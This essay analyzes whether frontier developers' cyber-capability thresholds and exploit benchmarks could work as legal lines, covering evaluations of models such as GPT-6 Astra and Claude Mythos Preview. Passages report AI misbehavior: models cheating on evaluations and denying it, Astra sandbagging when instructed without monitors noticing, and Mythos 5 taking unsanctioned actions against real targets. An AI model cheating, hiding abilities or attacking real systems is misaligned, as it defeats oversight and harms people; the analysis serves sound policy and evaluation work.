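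Google DeepMind has a formal cyber threshold, which it calls a critical capability level. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, one cyber level covered a model that could significantly assist with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 version instead covered a model that gave enough help with such attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said its new definitions were sharper because they identified the threats that needed the strictest treatment.

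The older wording was better for a court because one expert could estimate what an attack costs with and without the model, and another could check the estimate. Nobody can measure expected harm to the world in a laboratory, because it depends on how many criminals get the model and how quickly their victims install updates.

Version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Reaching a critical level triggers security measures and deployment limits. ConductAtlas, which summarizes company policies, reports that Google must also write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

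### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI reached its first Critical finding in stages. For the first several months, it acted without claiming to know that any model had crossed a threshold.

| Date | Models | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All upcoming models | It plans "as though" each could reach High |
| February 2026 | One newly released model | It "treated" the model as High |
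| August 7, 2026 | Astra, before release | It "cannot rule out" Critical |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra | The model "meets" Critical |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Both "meet" Critical |

The first step followed a rapid rise in test scores. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In this kind of hacking puzzle, the solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the exercise because its models had become too good at it.

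OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had seen test results over the few days before its August statement and had reached its conclusion the previous night. It then ran more tests, and by September 1 it believed that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November finding on the two later models.

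OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed evidence, including results from ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives the faulty code and its fix, and must use the flaw to take control of the program. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest effort setting.

OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by the technology company noze. It still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

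The other scores also varied with the test. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws. In a test of software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own models, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. In a test that required analyzing programs without their source code, Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%.

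No single score decided the matter. The card's text gives no indicative threshold for Critical on the cyber tests, though it does for several biology tests, such as 0.600 on predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly.

Two trials on real software were probably more important. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy they had tested lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and gained full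 control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security company, to test Astra independently. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

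### Reading the Critical threshold as a lawyer would

Suppose a statute used the first route to Critical as its definition. A developer in OpenAI's position that wanted to show its model fell outside the definition would do best to start with the word "hardened", which the framework doesn't define. OpenAI counted the browser and the operating system as hardened. Irregular's report suggests that Irregular used a stricter standard, or at least tested more difficult targets. A court could get opposite answers from the two companies even if both were right about what they tested.

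Even OpenAI's experts were unsure at first how well protected the browser was, and they discovered that it lacked some protections only after Astra had broken into it. An inspector who stopped testing at hour 29 might have reported a success against a hardened target, and another inspector could have rejected that finding.

The word "many" is also hard to apply. The two trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results add more products, but a lawyer could argue that they don't count if the targets weren't fully hardened. "Critical", which comes before "systems", is hard to apply too. Billions of people use browsers, but a browser isn't critical in the same way as the software that controls a dam.

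"All severity levels" could mean that the model must exploit minor flaws as well as serious ones, or only that it can exploit even the most serious. The second reading makes more sense, because a model that exploited only catastrophic flaws would hardly be safer than one that also exploited minor ones. A court would probably adopt the second reading, but the developer could argue that the literal words support the first.

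In the browser trial, the experts noticed the missing protections and gave Astra a new target. A prosecutor would call this a second task, but the developer could call it human intervention, because the experts spotted a problem that Astra had missed and told it what to do next. If they had typed one instruction and left, everyone could agree that nobody helped Astra. In its summary of the threshold, OpenAI used a looser phrase, "without a person guiding each step". The trial clearly meets that wording but might not meet the framework's own.

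The second route to Critical requires an attack that runs "end-to-end", so meeting it depends on where an attack begins and ends. Astra's browser attack worked once the browser opened a prepared file, but an attacker would first have to persuade someone to open it. The attack on the operating system started with access to an account on the machine. A thief after a company's customer records would also have to get into its network, find the records and copy them without being noticed.

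The British government's AI Security Institute has since tested something closer to a complete attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. The network had stronger defenses than the institute's earlier one, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This supports OpenAI's finding, though a developer could still object that the simulation lacked the security staff who would monitor alerts at a real company.

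"Significant" or "meaningful" uplift, a common standard in these frameworks, is even less specific. Uplift means the extra ability that a model gives someone, so an evaluator has to know who that person is and what they could do before. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns novices with basic technical training, compared with people using the tools available in 2021. Its cyber threshold for High specifies neither the person nor the baseline. As with the hybrid virus at Boston University, two evaluators who chose different baselines could disagree about the same result.

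The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws, the methods and the likely damage. This helps within one company, but two companies with different scenarios could still reach different answers about the same model, since a model that greatly improves an amateur's work might save a government hacking team only a few hours.

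Evaluators would probably agree on which of two models is better at hacking, as OpenAI, Irregular and the institute did when they all found Astra far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. They would be much less likely to agree on whether a model near a threshold had crossed it, because the wording relies on undefined adjectives.

### Changing the line as models approach it

When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level and said it expected to update the framework before it had one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical capability. The September system card repeated the 2025 cyber threshold, except that it refers only to "the model" where the original refers to a "tool-augmented" model. The change made no difference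 in this case because Astra used tools in the tests, but in a statute it could lead to a dispute over whether what a model can do with tools still counts.

The promise to halt development was also flexible. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted a major run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The restart may well have complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. But the framework does not require an outsider to approve those safeguards, and OpenAI published only a summary of the report that judged them sufficient.

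Anthropic has revised its policy even more often, putting five versions (3.0 to 3.4) into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The changes it lists for version 3.3 include a revision to one of its weapons thresholds, so the thresholds can change as well as the procedures around them.

An earlier change drew more suspicion because of its timing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on May 14, 2025, and narrowed the company's promised protection against theft by insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model covered by that security standard. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was above the threshold for help with weapons. It applied the stricter protections because it could not rule this out, and the policy at the time allowed weaker protections only for models "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

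### The charge of self-judgment

Critics object that the same company writes the threshold, tests the model, decides whether the model has crossed it and can then change the wording. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's April revision, welcomes the new capability levels but calls the governance section "thin" and criticizes the framework for relying on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". The same objection applies to OpenAI, because the chief executive who makes the final decision is also responsible for the company's sales.

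Companies say they are still learning how to measure dangerous cyber capabilities and would be foolish to fix the wording now. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and promises to review it at least once a year. Anthropic said it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026 partly because capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

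The reply is convincing for tests. A framework that named the old capture-the-flag exercise or ExploitBench would now count a perfect score as evidence of capability, even though the score may partly reflect memorization. The reply is weaker for what a company promises to do when a model crosses a threshold. An outdated benchmark is no reason to relax security rules, but a company can replace the benchmark and relax the rules in the same revision.

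OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence against the most cynical version of the charge. The company could have used Irregular's report to argue that the model fell short of Critical, but it chose the stricter label and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of OpenAI, praised it for admitting in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in a different category, AI self-improvement.

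Still, the label burdened OpenAI less than the framework's wording suggests, since Astra went on sale two days after the announcement. The label was also a sign to customers that the model was unusually powerful. A developer whose export license depended on the label would have much stronger reasons to read "hardened" as Irregular apparently did.

### What a law could copy

The most useful parts for a legislature are the rules on when and how to test. OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release externally, and to major changes in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers retrain it. With small edits, a statute could use this list to define which changes require a new test. The clause on updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains would need more work, because a developer can say it expected the gains.

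OpenAI's testing conditions are also close to usable in a law. The company promises to test at the highest settings, with the best available scaffold and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats the result as the minimum the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it. A law could require the same conditions and a written report before release. It could also copy the Astra trials' rule that experts may not give the model ideas, and add a limit on hours and helper agents.

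These thresholds could not go into a criminal or export law as written, because the terms "hardened", "many", "operationally relevant" and "sufficiently minimize" leave the decision to whoever applies them. That may be tolerable when a company is choosing its own precautions, but a prosecutor would have to prove to a jury that each term was met. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does include numbers, but they are very high, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law begins at more than 50 people or $1 billion.

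A legislature would also have to leave out OpenAI's clause on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, as long as it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other developer. In a statute, that clause would let one company's violation weaken the legal duties of the rest.

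## Can a test score serve as a legal line?

A legislature could avoid words like "hardened" and "many" by using a number. Suppose a law controls any AI model that solves at least 50% of a fixed set of exploit-writing tasks. This limit is less firm than one on key length, because a model's score can vary with the testing method. On one public test, the same model has scored anywhere from 39% to 57%, depending on how the testers ran it and what they counted. A score can separate very strong models from weak ones, but near the line the outcome depends on the rules for testing, so the law has to state those rules as carefully as the 50% threshold.

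### One model on both sides of 50%

Those results come from ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that OpenAI later used on Astra. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits writing an exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. V8's normal defenses stay on, and the model has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool use. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each flaw and gave it credit for every step it completed in any run.

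Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not available to the public, completed exploits for 18 of the 41 flaws. It completed 16 when the testing software coached it with automatic reminders, for example to submit unfinished work. Anthropic combined the two setups and counted 21, according to a Chinese copy of its post on jixiaxue 知识库 (2026). The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own version with coaching, counted partial progress, and gave Mythos Preview 57.2% in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

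| What the testers counted | Mythos Preview's score | Controlled at 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits, no coaching | 18 of 41 (44%) | No |
| Complete exploits, with coaching | 16 of 41 (39%) | No |
| Complete exploits in either setup | 21 of 41 (51%) | Yes |
| Share of all steps completed, with coaching | 57.2% | Yes |

All four results are legitimate, so if the statute said only "at least 50% on ExploitBench", Anthropic's lawyers could cite the first row and the government's lawyers could cite the last.

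Partial credit can also make a weak model look stronger than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it scored 32% without completing a single exploit (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On the same test, the most capable models completed 20 of 41 exploits on average.

### What the law would have to fix

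The choice of tasks probably matters most. CyberGym uses 1,507 known flaws and requires only an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83.1% of them, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In *ExploitGym*, a successor by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), models start with such an input and must turn it into a working attack. Mythos Preview managed this for 157 of 898 flaws, or 17%. Hacking puzzles are easier for the best models, judging by the scores that AI World reports for Cybench and CAISI reports for CTF-Archive.

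| Test | Task | Size | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | 40 | 100% | – |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 285 | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 1,507 | 83.1% | – |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw, standard defenses off | 898 | 17% | 13% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit a known V8 flaw, defenses on | 41 | 44% | 0% |

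A 50% line would cover Mythos Preview on the first three tests but not on the last two. Defenses also make a large difference within a single test. When Wang and colleagues switched standard protections back on for the 157 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited, it exploited 45 of them.

The test also needs a rule for tools and scaffolds, and giving every model the same ones favors some models over others. In Lee and Brumley's tests, coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the V8 engine from 13 to 22. It cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. GPT-5.5's only complete exploit came when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. A common scaffold is easier to administer, but an attacker would use whichever one suits the model best.

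More attempts can turn a poor result into a good one. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker can often tell which attempt worked and discard the rest. A Mythos Preview run on ExploitBench costs about $204 on average, so 50 attempts at that price would cost roughly $10,000. The 92% figure is too high if the attempts fail for the same reason, such as a gap in the model's knowledge. Still, AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench with 30 tries at each puzzle.

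Time limits raise a fairness problem. Wang and colleagues stopped each run after two hours. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead, arguing that a time limit penalizes a model whose provider is slow that day and a spending cap penalizes one with high prices. Two hours was also too short for the best models. With six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits, while Opus 4.6 had almost stopped making progress after 30 minutes.

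A law must also specify which safeguards testers turn off. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the ExploitGym flaws with OpenAI's filters off. With the filters on and ordinary instructions, it made no progress toward an exploit, and the filters stopped 88% of its runs before it used any tools. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is much weaker, but CAISI found that it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks with its normal safeguards on. A rule based on tests of products as sold might therefore control the weaker model and exempt the stronger one. The law must also define "safeguards off", because CAISI disabled the outside filters on American models but left their refusal training in place.

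Lastly, the law has to define what counts as success. ExploitGym hides a piece of text that a model can reach only by breaking in, and Mythos Preview retrieved it in 226 tasks. Wang and colleagues counted only 157 because in the other 69 the model had used a different flaw from the one assigned. That is sensible for comparing models on the same problem, but a regulator would surely want to count the other 69 too, since a model that finds a flaw on its own is more worrying.

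Cheating by the model creates a harder scoring problem. The research group METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

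### How much a score of 46 proves

Even with every test condition fixed, chance affects the score. Suppose a model solves 46 of 100 tasks, the tasks are independent, and they fairly represent the targets that worry the government. The standard error, a measure of how far the score is likely to differ from the model's true success rate, is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, or from about 37% to 56% with a small correction known as the Wilson method. The model's true success rate may well be under the line, but it could also be comfortably over it.

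At the usual one-sided 5% level, a score of 41 or lower out of 100 shows that a model's true rate is below half, and a score of 59 or higher shows that it is above half. Scores from 42 to 58 show neither. The lower cutoff is 41 because a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 41 or lower about 4.4% of the time, but 42 or lower about 6.7% of the time. The same reasoning gives the upper cutoff. A criminal court would probably want stronger evidence, and at the 1% level the prosecution would need a score of at least 63 to show that the true rate is above half.

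A larger test narrows the range of undecided scores. With 898 tasks, as in ExploitGym, the range is about 47% to 53%. With 41 tasks, as in ExploitBench, it is about 37% to 63%, or 15 to 26 tasks solved. Every count of complete exploits that testers reported for Mythos Preview falls within that range. The true uncertainty on ExploitBench is probably greater, because all 41 flaws are in the same engine and a model that can exploit one may easily exploit similar ones.

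The law could control the score itself, whatever the model's true rate. Most of the statistics would then be irrelevant, but classification would depend partly on luck. If each test used a new set of 100 tasks, a model with a true rate of 46% would score 50 or more on about one test in four. The developer could get 47 in March and the regulator 51 in June without either making a mistake. Reusing the same 100 tasks would reduce the variation, since a model solves some tasks every time and others never. But the law would then control skill at 100 particular flaws, most of which software makers have already fixed.

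### Larger budgets and higher scores

Testers often limit how many tokens, or small chunks of text, a model may read or write. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a model's ability as a curve that rises with this budget. It reports that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take roughly 14 hours. About 8% of the institute's shorter hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, so a tester with a smaller budget would have recorded those as failures.

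AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. If a doubling adds two points, for example, a model that scores 46 needs four times the budget to reach 50. The person running the test needs no special skill to get this gain. On simulated attacks against whole networks, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off.

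Newer models usually gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. A low cap therefore underestimates newer models the most, and those are the models a law is most likely to target. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on one set of tasks because, without it, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they could handle. That cap is reasonable for tracking progress over time, but in a law it would let a developer present a limit on tokens as a limit on the model's ability.

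Chance also affects scores on these longer tests. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and two stronger models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. It proves that Kimi K3 can complete the attack. That would be enough under a law covering models "capable of" the attack, but far from enough under a law requiring a 50% success rate.

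### Tests that wear out

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. Mythos Preview led ExploitBench in May 2026 with 18 complete exploits, and Astra had a perfect score by September. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's annual AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Saturation matters less for a legal line than for a ranking, since a model that scores 100% is clearly over a 50% threshold. But ordinary models soon pass the threshold too. Claude Opus 4.5 already scored 51% on CyberGym, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so a law that set its threshold at 50% on that test would by now cover many products.

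Leaked tasks are more damaging because they change what a score measures. A model may have seen the answers in training or may find them during the test. CAISI reported in late 2025 that some models had looked up published solutions to Cybench puzzles, and that one answer had accidentally been left in a file the models could read. CAISI also found faulty graders, the programs that mark answers automatically. On CVE-Bench, a test that asks models to exploit known flaws, several models produced the effect the grader checked for without exploiting the flaw.

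SWE-bench Verified, a set of about 500 real software repairs, had both problems. It was one of the most widely quoted tests of programming skill until February 2026, when OpenAI said it had lost its value. Epoch AI reports that models had seen some of the tasks in training, and that many of the graders OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. If graders wrongly reject every answer to 10 of 100 tasks, a model that solves 50 will score about 45, while a leak might raise another model's score by any amount.

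OpenAI needed only an announcement to stop using SWE-bench Verified. If Congress had written the test into a statute, the faulty test would have remained law until Congress amended the statute, and a defendant could have challenged every disputed task in court.

### Developers and models with a reason to fail

Companies want high scores when they advertise a model, but a licensing law based on a test score would give them a reason to want low scores on that test. The simplest way to get a low score is to test without much effort, which needn't involve deceit. In the ExploitGym results, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15, largely because the newer model often stopped early on flaws it had assessed as unusable. A company hoping to avoid a license could have reported the 7 instead of pressing Opus 4.7 to continue and finding out what it could really do.

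A company could also train a model to do worse on the official tasks. A ban on this, like the ban on defeat devices in cars, works only if inspectors can detect violations, which may be hard. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A low score and a clean-looking record of the model's reasoning therefore aren't enough to rule out deliberate failure, though the result doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to.

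Models can also recognize that they are being tested, and AISI warned in April 2026 that they may then change their behavior, making the results less reliable. A related problem appeared that summer, when AISI tested models on two hacking challenges with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, some directed at real people and organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

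The technical paper leaves uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real people. In October 2026 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. A model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, so good behavior in a test may reflect sound training or only recognition of the test. The incident concerned what models choose to do, not what they can do, so it isn't evidence that any of them concealed a skill. But a capability score has the same weakness, because it measures ability only if the model is trying.

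A high score is better evidence of a model's abilities than a low one. Once reviewers have ruled out leaks and shortcuts, a working exploit proves the model can write it. A failure may mean the model lacks the skill, ran out of budget, refused or held back. A law could reasonably let the government rely on a high score but require a developer seeking an exemption to offer more than a low score.

### Why a rank can change when the model doesn't

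A leaderboard seems to avoid some of these problems, since a saturated test can still rank models if their scores differ. China's draft uses a place in the global top ten as one of its criteria for large models. But a model in tenth place would drop out of the top ten when a better one appeared, and could return if a company withdrew a higher-ranked model.

The choice of test can also reverse the order. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview easily beats GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 leads on the CTF-Archive puzzles by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. If two models have true success rates of 50% and 46%, the weaker one will score higher on about a quarter of 100-task tests.

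Early comparisons of the same two models were also misleading. Epoch AI found that models were scoring close to the maximum on many of the tests in use, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. Some people had also tried an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The order became clear only after harder tests appeared, and neither model had to change. Absolute estimates of a model's ability can also change when the model doesn't. When METR revised its set of software tasks in January 2026, its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation.

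The best argument for a relative measure is that controlling a model achieves little once an equally capable one is freely available. AISI found in July that the best open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A ranking would lift controls on a model at about the time anyone could download one as good. But a government worried about attacks on hospitals may still want to control an ability that several companies have. A top-ten rule would exempt the eleventh-best model even if all eleven could do the same damage.

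### What better testing can recover

Supporters of a numerical line reasonably argue that a regulator could address many of these problems by keeping the tasks secret, specifying how hard testers must try, allowing a margin for error and repeating the test.

Secret tasks prevent most of the leakage. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on OpenAI's private set of 20 recent V8 flaws, so the choice of test would decide which side of a 50% line it fell on. Some of the drop may have come from harder flaws. But 20 tasks are too few for a legal test, since a score of 8 out of 20 has a 95% interval of about 22% to 61%. The flaws in OpenAI's set became public over three months, and at that rate it would take 15 months to collect 100 from V8 alone. A regulator could also use flaws from other programs, but it would have to keep collecting new ones. Tasks may not stay secret for long if testers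 send them to a model on the developer's own servers.

Keeping tasks secret doesn't repair a faulty grader. CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench included private tasks, and CAISI still found the shortcuts in it. Better graders and human review help more. Lee and Brumley's grader sets random challenges that a model can pass only by demonstrating the skill. Wang and colleagues used two AI judges to check whether an exploit had used the assigned flaw. On 58 exploits that experts also reviewed, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed on 56. Asking a model whether it cheated is much less useful. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested had tried to cheat at some point, and models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

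If the rule fixes the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, a developer and an official should get similar scores from the same model, but those scores won't show the most it can do. Britain's institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which means raising the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks. That would have worked for Opus 4.6, which leveled off quickly on ExploitGym, but not for Mythos Preview, which was still improving after two hours. For the strongest models, the score would still be only a lower bound on what they can do.

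More demanding tests also need more secure laboratories. OpenAI's models were running ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive test conditions. A law that required every developer to test with safeguards off would have to specify how to contain the models, or the tests could cause the attacks the law is meant to prevent.

A law could account for statistical error by setting margins around a 50% line. It could control models that score 59 or more out of 100, clear those that score 41 or less, and send the rest for further testing. The drafters would still have to decide what happens to a model that stays in the middle. If the government must prove that a model is over the line, a model with a true rate of 55% will escape control about three times in four. If the developer must prove that its model is under the line, a model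 with a true rate of 45% will wrongly need a license just as often.

Repeat testing reduces the effect of luck, provided the law says how to combine the results. Averaging is the safer rule, because if officials could keep testing and use the best result, a model with a true rate of 46% would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching 50% at least once in four tests on fresh tasks. Repeating the same tasks is cheaper, but it can't show whether those tasks were a fair sample. At $204 a run, ten runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $204,000. A leading developer could easily pay that for a major release, but it would be a serious expense for a university laboratory.

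## What exactly is being controlled: the model, the protected product or the use?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 with the same weights, but the two could handle a request for an exploit very differently. Mythos 5 might write the exploit. Fable 5 would pass a risky request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A tester who asked Fable 5 for exploits could therefore be measuring Opus 4.8.

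A law that restricts "a model able to write exploits" has to define "model." The word could mean at least six things, and each leads to a different test and a different defendant.

| Legal object | What officials would test | Who would be liable | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | The model with all safeguards off | Whoever sends or publishes the weights | Answers from an online service |
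| Protected product | The service as customers get it | The company that runs it | Abilities that a later jailbreak or theft exposes |
| Model inside a scaffold | The assembled system | Whoever assembles it | Parts that people supply separately |
| Fine-tuned or distilled descendant | The new model | Whoever trained it | Versions that nobody reports |
| Single output | The text of one answer | Probably the company that runs the service | An exploit requested in pieces |
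| User's purpose | Evidence of intent and permission | The user | Attackers who lie, or whom the police can't reach |

### Weights, products and descendants

A rule on raw weights is well suited to controlling the transfer of a file. The American framework of January 2025 would also have governed where companies stored the weights. In much of the world, only firms headquartered in the most trusted countries could have stored them, and only in data centers with strict security, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Under a rule on weights, officials would have to test the weights without safeguards, because a thief could remove the safeguards. But such a rule would not cover a foreigner who asks an online service for exploits, unless the law also treats access as an export, which American lawyers dispute.

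A rule on the protected product deals with that customer directly and rewards developers for good safeguards. But safeguards change faster than any classification could. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively at launch, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and added a new classifier within weeks. If somebody finds a new jailbreak, a product that needed no license might need one the next day, even though its developer has changed nothing.

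The scaffold creates a similar problem. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the scaffold Anthropic used to find thousands of flaws. They put the target program on an isolated machine, gave the model Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, and sent a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had complete, working ones the next morning. A control on this scaffold would cover software that programmers use every day.

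Better scaffolds can also make models already on sale more capable, as OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) points out. A developer might correctly classify its model as below the threshold in March, and a customer might build a scaffold in June that takes it over. If the law covers the assembled system, that customer is liable, even though it may not know the threshold exists.

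Descendants of a model can differ sharply from it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, and then measured how often each would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

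| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted users, outside filters off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters changed almost nothing, because Sol's training still led it to refuse, but further training changed much more. Anyone with the skill and hardware can attempt something similar on a model with public weights, and the developer may never hear of it. A distilled model is even harder to trace, since it contains none of the parent's weights. The sensible course is to classify each descendant by its own results and hold its maker responsible, but the maker may be a graduate student who can't pay $200,000 for a thorough test.

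### Why "specially designed" does not fit a general model

The "specially designed" test in the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software also appears in US arms export rules. AI source code can count as controlled technical data if it was specially designed or modified for a listed weapon, according to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*. The test works well for a missile guidance program, because the missile's maker ordered the program for that purpose.

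Developers of general models, by contrast, describe cyber capabilities as a result of broader improvements. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. They said the ability "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws. OpenAI wrote that steady gains in agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job on its own, had "direct implications for cybersecurity."

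Under the American definition, such a developer could argue that nothing in its model is "peculiarly responsible" for exploits. If that failed, it could claim the general-purpose release. It might succeed even if its own safety team had shown before the sale that the model could break into every major browser, because knowing that a product can do something is different from designing it for that purpose.

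*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) questions whether the ability simply emerged. It hypothesizes that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious training on inventing cyberattacks and defending against them. This is plausible, because models learn well from tasks whose results a program can check, and a program can check whether an exploit works. But Anthropic's statement contradicts at least the strong form of the hypothesis. A court would need the training records to settle the matter. It would then have to decide how many hacking exercises, among millions of other tasks, make a model "specially designed" for hacking.

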